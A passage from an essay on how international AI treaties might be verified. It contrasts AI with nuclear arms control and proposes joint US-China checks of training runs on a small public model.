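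The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways. Inspectors can find traces of enriched uranium on a surface long after someone has moved the material, but a chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to forecast the weather. A state that obtains a bomb design still has to make the uranium or plutonium, while a thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. McNamara, of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, adds that governments control nuclear weapons, while private companies build most AI. Inspectors would therefore be asking for commercial secrets as well as military ones.

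Nuclear diplomacy was also slow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, about 25 years after the first bombs. It requires full inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, so the United States and China open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI treaty that required inspections of Kenya's data centres but let the United States and China choose which of their own to open would miss nearly all frontier development.

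The American and Soviet experience with nuclear testing is a closer match. In 1974, the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, a size threshold much like the one in the example, but for years they disagreed about how to measure an explosion from a distance. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The treaty came into force two years later, with new verification rules.

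American and Chinese engineers could try something similar with a small model that is already public. Each team would train it in its own country, and the other would visit, read the power meters and rerun a few segments of the training. The teams would find out whether these checks work on each other's hardware without either side revealing a frontier model.
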